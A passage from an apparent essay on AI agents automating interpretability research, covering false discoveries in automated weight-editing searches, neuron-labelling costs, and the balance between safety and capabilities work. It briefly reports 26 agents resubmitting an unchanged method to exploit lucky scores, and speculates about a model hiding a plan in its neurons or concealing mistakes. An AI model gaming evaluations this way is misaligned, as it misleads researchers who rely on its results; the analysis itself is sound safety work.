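Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 edits really improve the model by one point and the agent keeps every edit that scores at least one point above the original.

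| | Real improvements kept | Useless edits kept | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 5 | 23 | 18% |
| After a fresh test of those 28 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 83% |

The fresh test adds only 28 trials to the original 1,000, but it discards half of the remaining real improvements. It also works only once, because if the agent sees the new scores and keeps searching, the fresh questions become part of the search. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to report, so they treated a separate set of simulated conversations as the real test. The 26 agents that resubmitted an unchanged method deliberately exploited the same kind of luck.

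In Hu and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain found during the search could disappear on new questions. The table gives changes in percentage points for their larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. The middle column gives the best gain during the search, and the last gives an edited model's result on questions that Astra hadn't used.

| Benchmark | Gain during search | Change on new questions |
|---|---|---|
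| Mathematics | +29.69 | −0.35 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | +6.25 | +1.01 |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | +6.82 | −1.11 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +4.63 | −0.74 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +13.89 | +1.85 |
| Science problems (SciBench) | +12.50 | +3.03 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | +16.67 | +1.54 |

The average gain falls from 12.9 points to 0.7. Luck is one cause, and the difference between the mathematics tests is another. The practice set included hard competition problems, while the unedited model already scored 97.70% on the final test and had almost no room to improve. A researcher who reported only the search results would still have claimed seven successes.

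Astra itself was more careful. In the first four rows of the table and in two of its searches on the smaller model, it kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that the edit helped. Agents can evidently leave a model unchanged when they can't confirm an improvement, if their instructions allow it.

False discoveries probably do more harm to interpretability than to capabilities research. A company can catch a false efficiency gain by running one more benchmark, but a false explanation of a circuit can go uncorrected for years, because no standard test would expose it and later studies may build on it.

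### Could agents make models legible in time?

Cheap agent labour could also help safety researchers read models much more thoroughly. Nick Cammarata claims that most neurons each stand for one central concept, and argues that this may make interpretability far more tractable than researchers assumed, "possibly in the near term". He thinks each explanation of a neuron narrows down the explanations of others, as answers do in a crossword. On this view, mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for one vague concept such as deception.

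*I Can See Everything* quotes one of his examples, which shows why agents suit this work. A neuron in a leading language model responded to "pr", to long strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali text. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" words there too. An agent can do this kind of checking for every neuron, while a person would give up after a few hundred.

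Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons in 2023. Working with current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The gain partly reflects a more generous standard. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

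Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to labelling every neuron in a model. If an agent needed ten minutes per neuron, a guess for illustration, labelling all of GPT-2 XL would take 51,200 hours. At $4 an hour, that would cost about $205,000, and 30,000 agents could finish in under two hours. One person working at the same pace for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 25 years. Labelling a model with 10 million neurons would cost about $6.7 million, which a large developer could easily afford.

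Nanda's deeper concern is that labels for single neurons don't add up to a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might be harmless alone but contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and checking each for ten minutes would cost more than $31 billion. There are far too many larger combinations to check. Cammarata's crossword argument partly answers this, because a good map should show which combinations are worth checking. But a model hiding a plan would presumably use combinations that look unimportant.

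Nanda is also reluctant to predict what very large numbers of AI systems could achieve as researchers. In 2025 he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing was likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. He made an exception for research by huge numbers of capable AI systems, which might lead to breakthroughs he couldn't foresee or make it practical to inspect every feature in detail. He thought that using such systems to supervise other AI should probably take priority over interpretability. His reluctance to predict seems sensible, since forecasts based on a few dozen human researchers are a poor guide to what a workforce thousands of times larger could do.

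A thorough map would also interest people who want better products. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes the hope of using interpretability to steer models towards "more performant, reliable, and aligned AI". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during OpenAI's talks with Goodfire. It's unclear whether he had safety, performance or both in mind.

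### What would tilt the balance?

The most informative sign of a larger spillover would be an agent's edit that improves a strong model with no obvious fault, and does so on new questions by more than ordinary fine-tuning at the same cost. Weight editing has so far worked best on a small model that couldn't finish its answers. If it starts to work on models without such faults, a success rate of 10% becomes easier to believe. Spillover would also grow if developers gave agents the whole interpretability literature and told them to reduce costs, which developers could do without disclosing it.

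Better tests of understanding would shift this research towards safety. A developer could require an agent to predict, before running anything, how an edit will change a model's behaviour on new prompts, and then score the prediction automatically, as in a benchmark. A description that merely sounds right wouldn't earn a high score. The test would still reward some knowledge that helps capabilities, because anyone who can predict the effect of an edit can choose useful edits. To favour safety more strongly, the developer could choose questions with little commercial value, such as whether the model can detect that it is being tested or would hide a mistake.

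How companies divide their agents' time matters as much as how well the agents work. Suppose a developer has 30,000 agents and assigns 300 of them to safety-motivated interpretability. Moving another 300 from capabilities research would double the safety effort and reduce the capabilities effort by about 1%. Even if a tenth of the new safety work improved capabilities as much as direct research would, the move would still slow capabilities progress slightly. It would speed up that progress only if an hour of interpretability improved models more than an hour of direct research.
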